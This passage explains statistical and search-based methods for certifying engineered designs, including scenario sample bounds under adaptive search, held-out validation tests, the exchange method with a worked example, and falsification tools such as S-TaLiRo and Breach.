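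Keeping the same samples for every candidate prevents these lucky draws, but it lets the search adapt to the samples. If the list of candidates is fixed before the draw, the chance that any bad candidate passes is at most the number of candidates times 0.99^N. For a million candidates, 2,750 samples keep this chance below one in a million, only twice as many samples as one candidate needs.

In a real search, however, each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, and those scores depend on the samples. Suppose each round produces one of 100 possible scores. After r rounds, the search could have reached any of 100^r designs, depending on which samples were drawn. Covering all of them in the same way takes about 458 extra samples per round, so ten rounds need about 6,000 samples in total and 1,000 rounds need about 460,000. This is the worst case, and many searches use much less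 of the information in their scores, but the engineer can't assume that without knowing how the search works.

An engineer can usually get by with fewer samples by holding some back for a final test. The search can reuse the others without limit, and only the final design is tested on the fresh ones. Because the design is fixed before this test, 1,375 fresh samples are enough for the usual 1% limit. If the design fails and the search continues using that result, those samples are no longer fresh. Allowing for ten attempts takes about 1,600 new samples per attempt.

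Stricter limits require a much larger reserve. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs With Validation Tests* addresses this problem. According to its abstract, a reliable judgment typically takes a massive number of validation samples, and the paper proposes bounds that combine the validation results with the number of samples that determined the solution.

Engineers can also reuse the design samples to check a property that the optimizer didn't enforce, such as stability with an extra margin. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) count the samples that determined the design, add any other samples where the property fails, and put the total into Garatti and Campi's formula. If ten of 4,764 samples determined the design and the property fails on 40 others, the total is 50 and the limit is 2.1%.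 The limit is higher than the observed failure rate of 0.8% because it allows for an unrepresentative draw and for the use of the same data in the design.

### Adding the worst violation as a test

Instead of drawing test points at random, an engineer can look for the places where the current design fails. The exchange method does this in a loop:

1. Find the best design that passes the current tests.
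2. Find the time, position or input where this design has its lowest safety margin g.
3. If g is zero or more there, stop.
4. Otherwise, add that point to the tests and return to step 1.

The earlier example from López and Still shows how much the objective matters. The goal is to make x₂ as small as possible while keeping (x₁ − t)² + x₂ ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 1. If the first tests are at t = 0 and t = 1, the optimizer puts x₁ halfway between them and sets x₂ to −0.25. The worst violation is at t = 0.5, so the method adds a test there. The optimizer then moves x₁ to the middle of one of the two remaining gaps, and the process repeats. Because the objective doesn't favor any value of x₁, the method has to add tests in every gap. Reducing the violation below one millionth takes 511 additional tests, which form an even grid.

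Now suppose the cost also includes (x₁ − 0.3)², which makes values of x₁ near 0.3 preferable:

| Solution | Test added before it | x₁ | Deepest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | 0.28125 | 0.00098 |

Each new test halves the gap around 0.3 and divides the violation by four, so nine more tests bring the violation below one millionth. Moving to the other gaps would not improve the optimizer's objective, so the method can leave them untested.

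Safety depends entirely on step 2. If the search for the lowest margin gets stuck in a local minimum, it may miss a violation elsewhere and report that the design is safe. Sampling g on a fine grid brings back the original problem, because violations can still occur between grid points. Zhang and colleagues tested an exchange method that sampled at intervals of 0.001, and their simulated drone still escaped from its cage. Step 2 has to produce a proven lower bound on g, for example by adaptive bisection with a valid Lipschitz bound.

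With such a bound, a design that passes step 3 is safe even if the optimizer in step 1 is random, very powerful or adversarial. But step 1 must find the true optimum each time for the final design to have the lowest possible cost, and for the earlier, unsafe solutions to give lower limits on that cost.

The tests the method collects don't support a scenario guarantee, because the engineer didn't draw them independently at random. For example, the nine additional tests above don't show how a different design would perform across the whole range of t.

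The patch-and-rerun routine for the solar panels resembles the exchange method, but it could also reveal missing rules, while the exchange method only checks for violations of existing ones.

### Searching for violations without a proof

Falsification tools carry out step 2 without the proof. They simulate a fixed design with different inputs, using an optimizer to search for an input that pushes the safety margin below zero. The tools S-TaLiRo and Breach measure this margin with the robustness of signal temporal logic. If a tool finds a violation, an engineer can replay it, and it is real as long as the simulator is correct. If the tool finds nothing, the design may be safe or the search may have been too weak.

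The margin has to vary in a way that guides the search. The small neural network in an earlier section gave an output of zero everywhere except on a narrow bump between 0.51 and 0.59. If a tool starts outside the bump, the margin is the same in every direction, so there is no slope to follow. A random input lands on the bump 8% of the time, and from there the tool can follow the slope up to a violation. If ten inputs each had to fall in a window that narrow, the chance per attempt would be about one in 93 billion.

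In the 2026 neural-network competition, one verifier found more than six times as many of the deliberately hidden counterexamples as another. An engineer who accepted every network in which the weaker verifier found no counterexample would have accepted many faulty ones.

A falsification tool that seems reliable on ordinary designs may also fail against a large search. Suppose a search produces a billion candidates, one in a million has a flaw, and every flawed candidate scores better than any safe one. If the tool catches 99% of the roughly 1,000 flawed candidates, about ten still pass, and the search will choose one of them. To keep the chance of choosing a flawed design below 1%, the tool must miss no more than about one flaw in 100,000.

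It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on the winners. When the tool finds a violation, the engineer can add that input to the tests for all future candidates, as in the exchange method. One added test may eliminate hundreds of candidates that share a flaw, but candidates whose flaws appear at different inputs may each take another round.

Engineers can combine this guided search with random tests of the final design. If 1,375 fresh random runs find no violation, the violation probability is below 1% with 99.9999% confidence, regardless of how well the guided search performed. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 13.8 million runs without a violation. A guided search may find such a rare violation much sooner, but only if changes in the margin can steer it toward the violation.
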